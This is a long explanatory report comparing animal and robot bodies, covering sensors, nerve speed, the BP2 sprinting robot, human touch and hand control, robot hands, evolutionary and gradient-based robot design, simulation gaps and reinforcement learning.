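The best light sensors, living or engineered, can respond to a single photon, and a human eye has about as many receptors as a 100-megapixel phone camera has pixels. Engineered strain sensors can detect stretching at least a thousand times finer than the most sensitive living ones can, but animals have far more sensors. Human mechanoreceptors, the nerve endings that respond to pressure, stretch or vibration, include 200,000 touch receptors and 50,000 stretch receptors according to the main article, but a tenth of each according to the supplement. Robots typically have fewer than 100 comparable sensors, about one per joint, so even by the lower count people have more than 250 times as many. Sensitive skin for robots exists, but Frey and colleagues report that it wears out too soon and is hard to build into robots.

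Cables carry signals much faster than nerves do. The fastest nerves of land mammals carry signals at about 120 metres a second, so a signal takes 8.3 milliseconds to travel along a one-metre leg. A standard industrial network can update 100 motors in 0.1 milliseconds, and the quickest computer cables take about a thousandth of a millisecond. Faster nerves have to be thicker, and nerves as fast as cables would not fit inside a leg.

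The brain comparison is the weakest of the set. Burden and colleagues compare the human brain's 86 billion neurons with specialised chips that imitate neurons, the largest of which had a million, but most robots use ordinary computers. In *Why can animals outrun robots?* (2024), a commentary on the article, Burden concedes that the comparison is probably unfair because artificial neurons are much simpler than real ones. He also points to a parasitic wasp that destroys all but about 400 of its 7,400 neurons before adulthood and can still fly and find hosts. Frey and colleagues report that the learned policies that control robots walking over rough ground generally have fewer than 10 million adjustable numbers, a tiny fraction of the size of a language model. A shortage of neurons is therefore unlikely to have held robots back.

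### Is the problem integration?

Burden and colleagues reasoned that if animals ran better without having better parts, the difference must lie in integration, meaning how well the parts work together. They allowed partial exceptions, such as fat's effect on range. To support the inference, they imagined a cyborg that combined the best animal and engineered parts, with fat for fuel, a carbon-fibre skeleton, muscles, sensors everywhere, fast cables and an enormous brain. In a simulation, roboticists could also give it an unbreakable frame, ideal motors and perfect knowledge of its position and surroundings. The team suspected that even this creature would not approach the agility or robustness of a real animal.

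They named four obstacles to integration, one of which is that engineers lack good measures of running ability. For example, in *Draft* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring robot designs, simulated robots scored higher for standing still than for trying to climb a step and falling, so their policies learned not to try.

Trade-offs are another obstacle. None of that tool's designs was best at speed, climbing, resisting pushes and efficiency all at once. Kaushik Jayaram, one of Burden's co-authors, says in CU Boulder's *Robots can’t outrun animals (yet). A new study explores why* that making a robot faster in a straight line may make it worse at turning. His penny-sized HAMR-Jr is very fast for its size, but it moves clumsily sideways and over bumps.

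The team's third obstacle is emergence, in which a combination behaves differently from any of its parts. The supplement gives an example from HAMR, HAMR-Jr's larger predecessor. Its tiny actuators produce over 300 watts per kilogram when they vibrate freely at 1,600 times a second. Attached to the robot's legs, they resonate at 75 times a second and produce 38 watts per kilogram, so comparing only the separate parts would overrate the robot eightfold.

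The last obstacle is the number of possible designs. Twelve design choices with ten settings each allow a trillion different robots, and simulating them all at a thousand a second would take 32 years. Burden and colleagues therefore recommend perfecting small groups of parts that work together, such as a motor with its gears, spring and sensor, and building robots from those groups.

Elimination is a weak way to prove any of this, because it works only if the list of parts is complete and the measurements capture what matters, and neither is certain. The team measured control hardware, by counting neurons and timing cables, but not the quality of the control policy. The effects of bad software were therefore counted in the remainder, which the team called integration, and were probably a large share of it. The speed of Boston Dynamics' Spot robot rose from 3.8 to 5.2 metres a second after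 researchers matched their simulator more closely to the robot. The gap itself is also imprecise. Burden explains in a commentary that the team scored whole robots only coarsely, partly because they "did not want to dunk on our colleagues". Nobody had built or simulated the cyborg.

A later robot, BP2, provides better evidence. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this 36-kilogram four-legged robot ran at 10.74 metres a second outdoors. Its hind-leg motors peaked at about 1,765 watts. Hound, which held the previous record for electric robots, reached only 6.5 metres a second, although its hind-leg motors were nearly as powerful, peaking at about 1,706 watts.

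Designers usually make a robot's legs as light as they can, so the motors have less to swing. Tao and colleagues looked for a way to use the legs' mass. They started from Christiaan Huygens's 1665 observation that two pendulum clocks on a shared beam synchronised because each moved the beam, which moved the other. In a running robot, the trunk acts as the beam. According to their model, at 10 metres a second the hip needs about 250 newton-metres to reverse the thigh at the end of its backward swing, 2.5 times what its motor can produce. The movement of the other limbs, transmitted through the trunk, supplies the rest. The team then used the model to choose the gears and other hardware together with the gait.

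BP2 and Hound differ in many respects, so this does not prove that the pendulum effect caused the extra speed. But the extra speed did not come from more powerful motors, and Burden and colleagues would have predicted that.

### What has changed since 2024

Some of the 2024 findings are out of date. The fastest legged robot then was WildCat, a larger machine with a petrol engine, and BP2 is 22 per cent faster. Burden and colleagues, however, claimed that animals were faster than robots at every size, and for an animal of BP2's size this still holds. Tao and colleagues cite a formula based on 171 mammal species, in which top speed in kilometres per hour is

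v = 25.5 m^0.26 × (1 − e^(−22 m^−0.6))

for a body of m kilograms. At 36 kilograms this gives 60 kilometres an hour, and BP2 managed 39. Humans, whose running records robots have beaten, are an easier target. A typical mammal of 70 kilograms would reach 63 kilometres an hour, while the best sprinters peak at about 43.

BP2 is still slow to start. Over the first five metres of a 100-metre sprint, it accelerated at 2.4 metres per second squared, less than untrained adults (2.8) and half as much as a trained sprinter (4.8). Tao and colleagues attribute this to the explosive force of muscle, but if motors really are stronger for their weight, the cause may instead be BP2's gait or grip. Once it is moving, BP2 is limited by motor heat rather than muscle fatigue. On a treadmill it stayed above 10 metres a second for 86 seconds, until it had too little torque left to keep its balance. During the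 run, its most heavily loaded hip motor warmed by about 1.8 degrees a second, or some 155 degrees in all. Electric motors can often sustain the high power quoted for them only briefly.

Robots have also improved on rough ground, where Burden and colleagues thought they could only move slowly. Frey and colleagues report that policies trained entirely in simulation now carry robots over rubble, gaps and high obstacles. Simulators still model soft soil and feet caught in vegetation poorly, and robots seldom place their feet as carefully as a hiker does on loose stones. Range has improved too, with Raibo2 becoming the first four-legged robot to complete a marathon through very careful energy use rather than a new kind of battery. Animals still lead in stored energy and in the number of touch sensors.

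### Efficiency, weight and price

The working document and the 2024 study conflict less than they seem, because they seldom measure the same thing. Cameras equal the eye on Burden's measures, which are the number of receptors and the faintest light they detect. The working document starts from a camera sensor made in 2003 that used ten times the eye's power, responded ten times more slowly and was a hundred times less precise. Multiplying these factors makes the camera 10,000 times worse, though the author qualifies this figure slightly because the eye sees sharply only at the centre of its view. A camera can match the eye's pixel count and still perform far worse per watt.

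Motors waste much less energy than muscles, so robots should use less energy than animals. The document says that walking machines are 100 times less efficient than animals. If that were true, they would have to lose the energy elsewhere, such as in gears, computers, clumsy gaits and the current a motor needs to hold a bent leg still. Most of those losses arise from how the parts fit together, so the figure would support Burden's explanation if anyone had shown how it was calculated.

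The largest gap between animals and robots is in manufacture, which Burden and colleagues do not consider. At the document's rate of about one kilowatt-hour per kilogram, the energy to make an 80-kilogram body costs $4. A robot that sells for $20,000 would cost 5,000 times as much. But an employer compares the robot's cost with a worker's wages, not with the price of the food that built the worker, and over 10,000 hours of work the robot costs $2 an hour plus upkeep. Energy would add less than that. Even a machine that used 10 kilowatts, about 100 times what a person runs on, would cost 50 cents an hour to power at the document's price. Wasting energy is a serious handicap mainly when a robot has to carry its own supply.

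The measurements therefore only partly support the premise that long optimisation yields designs that are hard to match. Muscle and bone are hundreds of millions of years old, yet engineers have equalled or beaten both, weight for weight. They have not equalled body fat, dense networks of touch sensors, or an animal's ability to grow with few resources and repair itself.

Performance per unit weight is also a poor measure for hands, where space is the scarce resource. According to the supplement, very small electric motors produce much less torque and power for their weight than larger ones. The wide, flat motors that improved robot legs get their torque from their width, so they do not fit in a finger.

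## The human hand and its sense of touch

People control their grip with thousands of touch nerves. Researchers disagree about whether robots can learn ordinary manual work without anything similar, even if their motors fit inside their fingers.

### How a person picks up and holds an object

Picking up a glass and putting it down takes several short actions, each of which ends when something makes or breaks contact. The fingers meet the glass, the glass leaves the table, and its base touches the table again. Touch nerves respond at each moment, but a correction takes about a tenth of a second to begin. This is too slow for touch to guide a quick movement continuously, so people predict the forces they will need and use touch to check the prediction.

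Weight is hard to predict because nobody can feel it until the object leaves the table. People rely on memory, or on the object's size and apparent material. In one experiment, a person lifted an 800-gram object and then a 200-gram one that they expected to weigh the same. The lighter object left the table early and had risen higher than intended by the time the person reacted, about a tenth of a second later. When an object weighed 800 grams instead of the expected 400, it failed to lift off on time, and the person slowly increased the force until it moved. One such mistake is often enough for people to correct their next lift.

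People also tighten their grip as the load on their fingers rises, without waiting for a slip. They normally squeeze only 10 to 40 per cent harder than they need to. The 300-gram glass in the earlier example needs at least 2.9 newtons from each of two fingertips, so a person would use between 3.2 and 4.1. If water then halves the friction, even the firmer grip is too weak, and the glass slides 1.5 centimetres in the first tenth of a second and 6 centimetres in two tenths. Willemet, Huloux and Wiertlewski (2022), in *Efficient tactile encoding of object slippage*, report that people can judge the friction and react in less than 200 milliseconds, which is just about fast enough to save the glass.

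The skin also gives some warning of a slip, because parts of the fingertip start to slide before the whole contact does. Willemet and colleagues measured how skin deforms at this stage and found that a program could predict from a few patterns of deformation whether an object was about to slide. In *High-resolution imaging of skin deformation*, Delhaye, Jarocka and colleagues (2021) slid a transparent surface across people's fingertips while recording from single nerve fibres, and all the fibres responded to slips. *Dexterous manipulation*, an experimental study of finger forces, cites earlier evidence that groups of these fibres signal how secure a grip is before any slip occurs.

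### Touch receptors and muscle sensors

Hairless skin has four main kinds of touch receptor, each with its own type of nerve fibre. Corniani and Saal (2020), in *Tactile innervation densities across the whole body*, give these estimates for the palm side of a young adult's hand:

| Receptor | What its fibres respond to | Fibres in one hand | Fibres per square centimetre at the fingertip |
|---|---|---|---|
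| Meissner corpuscle | Skin movement, including slips | 7,310 | 141 |
| Merkel cell | Steady pressure, edges and shapes | 4,250 | 70 |
| Ruffini ending | Stretching of the skin | 3,230 | 12 |
| Pacinian corpuscle | Fast vibration, such as a held tool striking something | 2,200 | 25 |

The total of about 17,000 nerve fibres comes from a 1979 study by Roland Johansson and Åke Vallbo, though people often quote it as the number of receptors. The number of receptors is much higher because most fibres branch, and one hand has more than 155,000 Meissner corpuscles alone. Corniani and Saal put the total for the whole body at about 230,000 fibres, which favours the higher of Burden and colleagues' two counts.

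Muscles have sensors too. Muscle spindles respond to a muscle's length and to stretching, while Golgi tendon organs respond to tension. Many of the muscles that move the fingers are in the forearm, so a person whose fingertips are numb can still sense roughly where the fingers are and how hard they are pressing. The skin on the back of the hand also helps, because it stretches when the fingers bend.

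### What people can do without touch

*Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, a September 2025 essay by Brooks, describes two videos from Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and the same task takes her four times as long. She repeatedly fails to get a match out of the box, cannot pick up one that has fallen on the table, and fumbles with the one she finally lights.

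The videos show that a person with good eyesight and normal muscles may become very clumsy when her fingertips go numb. They also show that a person can light a match without feeling in the fingertips. Because they cover only one woman and one task, they can't show how large the effect usually is, or how much she would improve with months of practice.

Ung, Magnotti and colleagues (2025), in *Acute Loss of Tactile Input Leads to General Compensatory Changes*, ran a controlled experiment in which eleven people moved metal pegs 6 millimetres wide in and out of holes 6.5 millimetres wide. A hand surgeon numbed the thumb and two fingers of one hand by injection. Before this, participants could distinguish two points 3 or 4 millimetres apart on a fingertip, but afterwards they could not do so even at 15 millimetres. Everyone still finished the task, but significantly more slowly. Six of them also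 had salt-water injections, which did not have this effect, so the injection itself did not cause the slowing.

People with numb fingers made up for some of the loss of touch by watching their hands. In the first of the two experiments, people placing pegs normally looked ahead of their hand by 159 milliseconds, but with numb fingers the lead fell to 73 milliseconds. These five people showed no clear sign of learning over 160 placements, though that is very little practice compared with a lifetime of using touch.

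The effect of numbing the fingers depends on the grip. *Loss of haptic feedback impairs control of hand posture* (Miall, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which seven of ten people dropped an object while their fingertips were numb. In *Temporary Nerve Block at Selected Digits Revealed Hand Motor Deficits*, by contrast, nobody dropped a 665-gram device, and people gripped it about as hard as they had before the numbing. They held it with three or five digits, whereas most earlier experiments had used a pinch and lighter objects. People with numb fingers have more trouble with unexpected forces. When an object pulled unpredictably at numbed fingers that they could not see, they often failed to tighten their grip at all.

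Miall and colleagues studied three people who had lost all touch and position sense in their arms and hands 15 to 40 years earlier, although their muscles worked normally. All three relied on sight to lift everyday objects, and often stretched out the fingers they weren't using or folded them into the palm. The man found only two of 18 everyday manual tasks difficult, but he did most of the 18 in his own way. The two women found the eight hardest tasks difficult or impossible. Another patient with severe sensory loss took about 14 minutes to fill a pegboard, ten times as long as usual.

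One of the two women, G.L., also took part in *How predictive is grip force control*, which compared her with three healthy people as they moved an object. It concluded that people need intact feedback even to predict how hard they will need to grip. If that holds beyond one patient, touch keeps a person's predictions accurate as well as correcting their grip. A robot might therefore need touch more for learning a skill than for performing it.

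### Brooks's case against learning from video

Brooks uses the match videos in an argument about how robots learn. Figure and Tesla, two companies that make humanoid robots, plan to train them largely on video of people using their hands. They hope to repeat the success of speech recognition, image labelling and language models, in which networks trained on huge amounts of data overtook methods designed by hand. Brooks replies that engineers in all three fields already knew how to capture the right signal.

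Speech systems usually cut a microphone's output into frames of perhaps 25 milliseconds and measure the strength of different frequencies before learning from it. These methods grew out of work on telephone networks, which had established what a listener needs to understand a voice. Image networks start with a grid that keeps neighbouring points together, and their early layers imitate cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Language models start with writing, which people invented to carry language across distance and time, and software divides it into pieces from a standard set of some 50,000.

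Brooks argues that nobody has developed a way to record touch, send it and play it back. Since people rely on touch for handwork, video leaves out much of what a robot has to learn. He calls the attempt to teach robots without touch data "probably dumb" and "an expensive mistake". He also doubts that robots are learning the right kind of thing. Most learn a policy that turns the latest sensor readings directly into an action, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust its steps. The research on lifting supports him here, since it shows that people divide a lift into stages and check each one by touch.

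But three successes that built on old recording technology don't show that such technology is necessary, and walking is a counterexample. Niu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming*, trained the legs of their humanoid entirely in simulation, using joint positions, joint speeds, rotation and the direction of gravity. There was no tradition of recording people's sense of balance and playing it back to others, but the policy still worked on the real robot because a simulator can calculate those signals fairly accurately. Touch is harder to simulate because of the friction and contact problems described earlier, and this may matter more than its lack of a recording tradition.

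Robots have also done a good deal of manual work without touch. Of the ten earlier humanoid systems that Niu and colleagues list, eight had no touch sensing. Brooks cited a list of fifteen household challenges by Benjie Holson, a colleague at his company, as examples of what any eight-year-old can do and robots cannot. Later in 2025, Physical Intelligence tried tasks from that list, and its robots completed them about half the time using cameras and simple two-fingered grippers. This is strong evidence that such tasks don't require a humanlike sense of touch. It is weaker evidence for learning from video, because the robots also learned from recordings of robot movements.

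### Surgery and teleoperation

Surgeons have long done delicate work with little sense of touch. For more than twenty years, those using Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci robot felt almost none of the force on its instruments. They judged how hard they were pulling a stitch by watching the thread and the tissue. Surgeons completed millions of operations this way before the company introduced a model with force feedback in 2024.

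The picture on a surgeon's screen must therefore contain enough information to do the job, at least for someone who already knows how thread and tissue behave. The surgeon learned much of that by touching things. A robot would have to learn it from video, practice or sensors. So Brooks's argument is more convincing about how hard it is to learn from video than about what a trained robot can do by sight.

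Ordinary teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot at a distance, has further limits. Brooks quotes Holson as saying that operators feel no force at the wrist and can do little with the robot's fingers except open and close them. A robot that only imitates its operator has the same limits. Holson guessed from videos that the resulting robots were accurate to between 1 and 3 centimetres.

A group at MIT led by Pulkit Agrawal is trying to record more than video. It built a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own. The wearer's fingers move the robot's fingers, whose touch sensors record each contact. Brooks first wrote that the glove reproduced these contacts on the wearer's skin, but later corrected this to say that the wearer feels only the forces at the joints. He thinks the glove is a step beyond video but still far from capturing human touch.

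### A robot that learns to predict touch

Niu and colleagues tested whether touch helps a robot learn. Their policy, Humanoid Transformer with Touch Dreaming (HTD), controls a robot using cameras on its head and wrists and 1,062 touch readings from each hand. Operators wearing virtual-reality equipment recorded about an hour of examples for most of the five tasks. The tasks included folding a towel, scooping cat litter and fitting a T-shaped block into a base with 3.5 millimetres to spare. That tolerance is finer than Holson's guess but coarser than the half millimetre Ung's volunteers had.

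HTD was trained to predict both the next movements and what the touch sensors would register shortly afterwards. In 20 trials of each task, it succeeded 30 percentage points more often on average than the better of two standard policies, one with touch and one without. The reported gains imply success rates of about 63 per cent for HTD and 33 per cent for the better standard policy.

Touch was responsible for only part of this improvement. HTD also used a different network, which Niu and colleagues think helped it to walk and turn while carrying cups of tea. They therefore removed parts of the system one at a time and repeated two of the tasks. Giving the policy touch readings without training it to predict them slightly lowered its average success rate. The best version, which predicted a compressed summary of future readings, succeeded 30 per cent more often, in relative terms, than a version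 that predicted the raw numbers, many of which were noisy or close to zero.

This result partly supports Brooks, because raw touch data helped little until the network had a better way to represent it. However, HTD learned that representation during ordinary training. The engineers arranged the readings from each part of the hand as a small image, but they did not need a full theory of touch.

Other researchers treat touch as a kind of image. In a GelSight sensor, a small camera inside the fingertip films a soft pad as it deforms, so programs can use methods developed for vision. Sensors still differ so much that a policy trained with one may not work with another. *FTP-1* (2026) presents a touch policy intended to work across sensors. A common way of recording touch may therefore be emerging, though it is far less established than digital photography.

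### Robot hands compared with human hands

Comparisons of robot hands rest mainly on makers' figures, which should be treated with care. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, found that nobody outside the makers had measured any of the degrees of freedom, forces, weights or prices in its tables. A degree of freedom is one independent way a hand can move, but some makers' figures are hard to compare because several joints may share a motor. "Fingertip force" covers six different measurements, including pinch strength and resistance to having an object pulled away.

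The human figures below come from *Ruka-v2* (2026) and Corniani and Saal. The robot figures are makers' specifications and prices, reported in the survey, in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), in *RAPID Hand Prototype* (2025), and in *ISyHand* (2025).

| Hand | Degrees of freedom | Price | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | More than 20, plus 3 in the wrist | None | About 17,000 touch fibres; heals itself |
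| Shadow | 20, plus 4 linked movements | About $100,000 | Moved by tendons; needs frequent maintenance |
| Sharpa Wave | 22 | Not reported | Human-sized; 20 newtons at the fingertip; touch sensors in each finger |
| Allegro | 16 | $15,000 to $17,000 | Four fingers, with a motor at each joint |
| Barrett | 8 | $25,000 | Three fingers |

The best robot hands have about as many degrees of freedom as a human hand. According to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, experts mostly agree that human-level dexterity needs about 20, and that more than 40 would be largely redundant. But extra joints don't guarantee skill, and Physical Intelligence's robots did many household tasks using two-fingered grippers with far fewer joints.

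Human hands are probably stronger than robot hands. Adults can typically pinch with 50 to 80 newtons between the thumb and a fingertip, while Sharpa's maker gives 20 newtons for one finger, but the two tests may not be equivalent. A human hand also has 16 times as many touch fibres as HTD's robot hand has touch readings, though this ratio probably exaggerates the practical difference. Corniani and Saal estimate that people lose 5 to 8 per cent of their touch fibres every decade, or between a quarter and a third by their seventies, yet most people of that age can still button a shirt.

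Durability is a bigger problem. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* calls it the first obstacle to putting such hands to work. A robot that grasps ten objects a minute for eight hours a day makes 1.2 million grasps in 250 working days, and its skin and tendons do not heal. Robot hands can need repair even in the laboratory, and Niu and colleagues thank a helper for fixing theirs. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry, so most factory robots still use suction cups or the two-fingered gripper developed in the 1960s.

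Much of the price comes from 16 to 20 motors, each only 6 to 8 millimetres across. Designers can instead put larger motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with tendons, as the human body does. *DexLink Hand* (2026) objects that this makes the forearm bulky and gives up direct measurement of the joint angles, which people can sense through their muscles and skin. Some hands are cheaper, and *ISyHand* puts the price of one research design at about $2,000, but *DexLink Hand* concludes that designers still struggle to combine dexterity, small size and low cost.

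### Hardware, data or control?

*Ruka-v2* argues that algorithms have advanced while hardware remains a major bottleneck. Teleoperation is a rough test of this, because a person's skill replaces the robot's policy. If an operator can do a task through the robot, the hardware is good enough for that task. Operators performed all five of Niu's tasks to record training examples, but the trained policy failed more than a third of the time. For tasks like these, the main limits are therefore data and control.

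Data and control are harder to separate. HTD did better than other versions trained on the same recordings because it learned to predict touch, so part of the apparent shortage of data is a weakness in how robots learn from it. Hardware also contributes to the shortage, because a hand without touch sensors cannot record touch, and a hand that often breaks collects less data of every kind.

An operator who can only open and close a robot's fingers cannot demonstrate how to move an object within the hand, such as turning a match between the fingertips, however good the learning method is. Progress on this skill probably depends on better hands and better ways of controlling them. For paid work, a skilled robot hand also has to last long enough to justify its price.

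## Experiments in automatic robot design and learned movement

Premise 3 of the argument for a long lag is that engineers have no way of improving robots' hands and control that is as powerful as natural selection. They do have several automatic methods. Some imitate natural selection inside a computer, and others follow a gradient, as neural network training does. How well these methods work depends heavily on which part of the robot they are improving.

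### Evolution inside a computer

Artificial evolution can search for a good design without anyone knowing the answer in advance, as long as designs can be written as strings of numbers and scored. *A biological perspective on evolutionary computation* (Miikkulainen and Forrest, 2021) describes the usual steps. A program turns each string into a design, tests it and records its score, or fitness. It keeps the highest scorers as parents, swaps parts of their strings, changes a few digits at random and tests the results. Suppose 11100, 01010 and 00111 score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The program drops 00111, and swapping the last three digits of the other two gives 11010 and 01100.

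In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, used this procedure to breed simulated animals made of blocks. Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* describes how a supercomputer tested populations of several hundred at swimming, walking, jumping or competing for a green cube. The "genes" specified both the blocks and the circuits that moved them, so body and control evolved together. The simulated physics was simple and contained mistakes, which the creatures sometimes exploited. Sims also published outtakes of creatures that had succeeded at the tests in ways he hadn't intended.

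Artificial evolution produced working hardware for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, three small satellites launched in March 2006. Hornby, Lohn and Linden evolved antennas for it with two programs, and the best antenna from each outperformed one that the mission's contractor had designed by hand. The first design took about 10 hours of computing, according to SpaceNews. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* reports that the programs needed only minimal changes when NASA later altered the satellites' orbit and therefore the antenna requirements. Antennas are unusually well suited to this method because they have no moving parts and engineers can calculate very accurately how radio waves behave around bent wire, so an antenna that scores well in the computer usually works well in reality.

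### Simulated bodies that evolve and learn

Sims's creatures inherited their control circuits, but animals also learn. Gupta, Savarese and colleagues simulated both evolution and learning in *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution* (2021). An outer loop evolved the bodies, and in an inner loop each new body learned from scratch how to move over a "lifetime" of 5 million steps. Its fitness was its performance at the end of that lifetime.

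The bodies consisted of a spherical head and up to ten cylindrical limbs on motorised hinges. A run began with 576 bodies. In each tournament, the program picked four at random, copied the fittest with a mutation (such as a longer limb or an extra pair of limbs), trained the copy, and removed the oldest body from the population. It ran 288 tournaments at once on 1,152 processors and trained about 4,000 bodies in under 16 hours. These were about one in 250 trillion of the possible designs.

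Selection was far stronger than in nature. A body stayed in the population until the program had added 576 younger ones, so it entered four tournaments on average. The fittest body won all four and left four offspring, while a middling one had to beat three rivals each time, so it left about half an offspring on average. The mean for all bodies was one offspring, so the fittest had an advantage of about 300 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the mutation in the earlier example of how an improvement spreads.

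Within ten generations, the best bodies took half as long on average to reach a fixed standard. In one lineage, the eighth-generation body's final performance was twice as good as that of its first-generation ancestor, and it matched the ancestor's final performance in a fifth of the time. The experiment selected only for final performance, not for fast learning. Gupta and colleagues think the bodies became more stable and wasted less energy, which makes them easier to control at every stage. The result is a version of the Baldwin effect, a conjecture from the 1890s that skills ancestors acquire slowly can appear early in their descendants' lives, even though the descendants don't inherit what was learned.

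The environment in which bodies evolved also affected how well they learned. Some populations evolved on flat ground, some on hills, steps and rubble, and some on that rough ground while pushing a box to a target. Gupta and colleagues then trained the best bodies from scratch on eight new tasks. Bodies from the box-pushing environment did better than those from flat ground on seven of the eight, and the gap widened when every body got only a fifth of the training. An engineer who wants a versatile body should therefore probably test candidates on something harder than a flat floor. However, the box-pushers only nudged and steered their box with claw-like arms and never had to grasp anything, and none of them was built as a physical robot.

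### Following the slope instead

Artificial evolution shows that a design has failed but not which part was at fault, so it wastes most of its trials. Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient automatic design of robots*, used calculus instead. Every step of the physics in their simulator is a smooth function, so a program can work backwards from the robot's speed and calculate how that speed would change if a given hole in the body were slightly bigger or a given muscle slightly further forward. The program then adjusts all the holes and muscles at once.

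Matthews and colleagues started with a soft rectangular robot, 20 by 14 centimetres, with 64 holes and 64 patches of muscle scattered at random. It hardly moved at first, but after nine rounds of changes, which took less than 30 seconds on a laptop, it moved at half a body length a second. Earlier evolutionary methods had tested thousands or even millions of designs. The team repeated the process from 99 other random starts, and the average final speed over all 100 was 0.45 body lengths a second. Most of the designs developed two or three backward-slanting legs, though legs were not part of the score.

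They also tried improving only part of the design. With the muscles fixed in random places, the average fell to 0.31, and with the shape fixed it fell to 0.08. These results fit well with Burden and colleagues' claim that integration matters more than the quality of the parts, at least for a very simple robot.

The team then cast one of the designs in silicone and pumped air into it twice a second. It moved significantly faster than an unoptimised robot made the same way. To get this result, they coated the robot and the floor in cornstarch to match the simulator's friction, and placed rails on either side to keep the robot straight, although it could move without them. Matthews and colleagues acknowledge that moving holes and muscles around may not work for the metal parts and rotating motors that most robots use. They had also improved only speed, and nobody had yet extended the method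 to make a robot fast, safe, reliable and economical at several jobs.

### Designing a body and its policy together

Roboticists call the joint optimisation of a body and its control policy co-design. It takes a lot of computation because each new body normally needs a new policy, and a good body can seem bad if its policy is poorly trained. *Learning Purposeful Co-designs of Bio-inspired Quadrupedal Robots* (2026) avoids this by first training one policy on a wide range of four-legged designs. The policy receives each design's measurements along with its sensor readings, so a program can compare bodies without training a new policy for each one. The designs have springs that share the load with the motors. The energy score includes the electricity a real robot uses even when its legs do no work, so that the search does not favour savings a real robot would not achieve.

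Much co-design is still done only in simulation. *Bridging Body and Brain* (2026) tests its method on twelve simulated tasks, including crossing rough terrain and handling objects. *Computational Design and Fabrication of Modular Robots with Untethered Control* (2025) produced three physical frog-like robots, one each for walking on flat ground, climbing a slope and swimming. A computer optimised their skeletons, but the researchers had to tune the gaits by hand before the robots worked well in the real world.

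BP2, a fast four-legged robot, is the most impressive machine designed by choosing hardware and gait together. People devised its pendulum model, so their physical insight contributed at least as much to BP2 as automatic search did.

### What artificial evolution lacks

Miikkulainen and Forrest compare artificial evolution with natural evolution on six points and find that it falls seriously short on three. Its populations are small and its selection is strong, as in Gupta's tournaments. This saves computing time, but it quickly eliminates mutations that are not yet useful, and the population tends to settle on a local optimum. Natural populations are large and selection is often weak, so such mutations can survive long enough to become part of a later improvement.

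Artificial genes also tend to describe the finished design directly, with one number for each feature. Real genes direct growth, in which cells respond to each other and to their surroundings, and a single change can alter many parts in a coordinated way. Researchers have tried giving programs rules for growth, but Miikkulainen and Forrest report that these programs often do no better than those that describe the design directly.

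Finally, nothing evolved in a computer has made a jump like the one from single cells to animals, in which separate individuals became parts of a larger one. They suggest that an equivalent would be simulated creatures that discovered how to build roads and vehicles and then evolved to use them. Biologists don't know how the natural jumps happened, so programmers have little to copy. In a lecture on *Open-ended Neuroevolution* (2026), Miikkulainen still listed weak selection, richer genetic codes and major transitions among the elements that could make artificial evolution more powerful.

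These shortfalls matter a great deal to anyone who wants a computer to produce something as rich as the living world, but they matter less for robots, because an engineer can put wheels, cameras and radio links into the starting design instead of waiting for them to evolve. An engineer can also calculate a slope that natural selection has to estimate. Disproving premise 3 therefore doesn't require a process that is powerful in the same way as natural selection.

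### Why a simulated success can fail on a real floor

A more immediate difficulty is that most of these optimisers work in simulation, and every simulator is inaccurate in some way, such as in the friction of a carpet, the delay in a motor or the slack in a worn gear. Optimisation makes the effect of these errors worse, because it tends to select designs that score higher in simulation than they would in reality.

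Suppose that 1,000 designs would all run at 1 metre a second in reality, and that the simulator misjudges each by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. The design that does best in simulation will appear to run at about 1.32 metres a second, but will really run at 1. With a million designs, the best will appear to run at about 1.49. A more thorough search can therefore widen the gap between simulated and real speed. Miikkulainen and Forrest mention a similar problem outside robotics, where programs that evolve repairs for faulty software sometimes find a weakness in the tests instead of fixing the fault.

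Testing physical robots, as natural selection tests real animals, avoids this problem but gives up the speed that made automatic search attractive.

### Reinforcement learning and randomised physics

Control is where automatic optimisation has gone furthest. In reinforcement learning, a robot learns a policy by trial and error against a score. The policy is usually a neural network, and during training it varies its commands to the joints slightly at random. The training program compares the score that followed each command with the score it had expected, and adjusts the network's weights to make the better commands more likely:

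Δθ ∝ A ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the list of weights, π(a | s) is the probability of giving command a when the sensors read s, and A is how much better than expected the result was. If A is negative, the command becomes less likely. Gupta and colleagues used a common version, proximal policy optimisation, which limits how much each update can change the policy.

A robot may stay upright by luck in a single trial, so engineers run thousands of simulated copies at once and average the results. The random error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent copies, so with 200,000 copies it is about 450 times smaller than with one.

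Engineers can vary the copies to prepare the policy for reality. In one copy the floor is slippery, in another the motors are weak, and in a third the sensors are noisy and something shoves the robot from the side. A policy must cope with all of these conditions to score well, so a real robot becomes just one more variation. Roboticists call this domain randomisation. It works only if reality lies within the range of variations, and too wide a range tends to produce an overcautious policy. *Learning Purposeful Co-designs of Bio-inspired Quadrupedal Robots* based its ranges on tests of a real robot. It also added errors to the settings of the simulated springs and changed them every 100 steps.

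The alternative is to make the simulator more accurate. Researchers made Boston Dynamics' Spot faster this way. CMU Robotics Institute's *New Framework From CMU, NVIDIA Enables Stiff Humanoids To Move With Agility* describes ASAP, a method that aligns simulated physics with real-world physics so that humanoids can copy athletes' signature moves.

### How Figure trained Helix 02

Helix 02, the system that controls Figure's humanoid robots, combines these methods. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes three layers that run at different speeds. System 2 interprets the scene and instructions such as "Walk to the dishwasher and open it". System 1 uses camera images, touch and joint positions to set a target position for every joint 200 times a second. System 0 turns those targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second while keeping the robot balanced.

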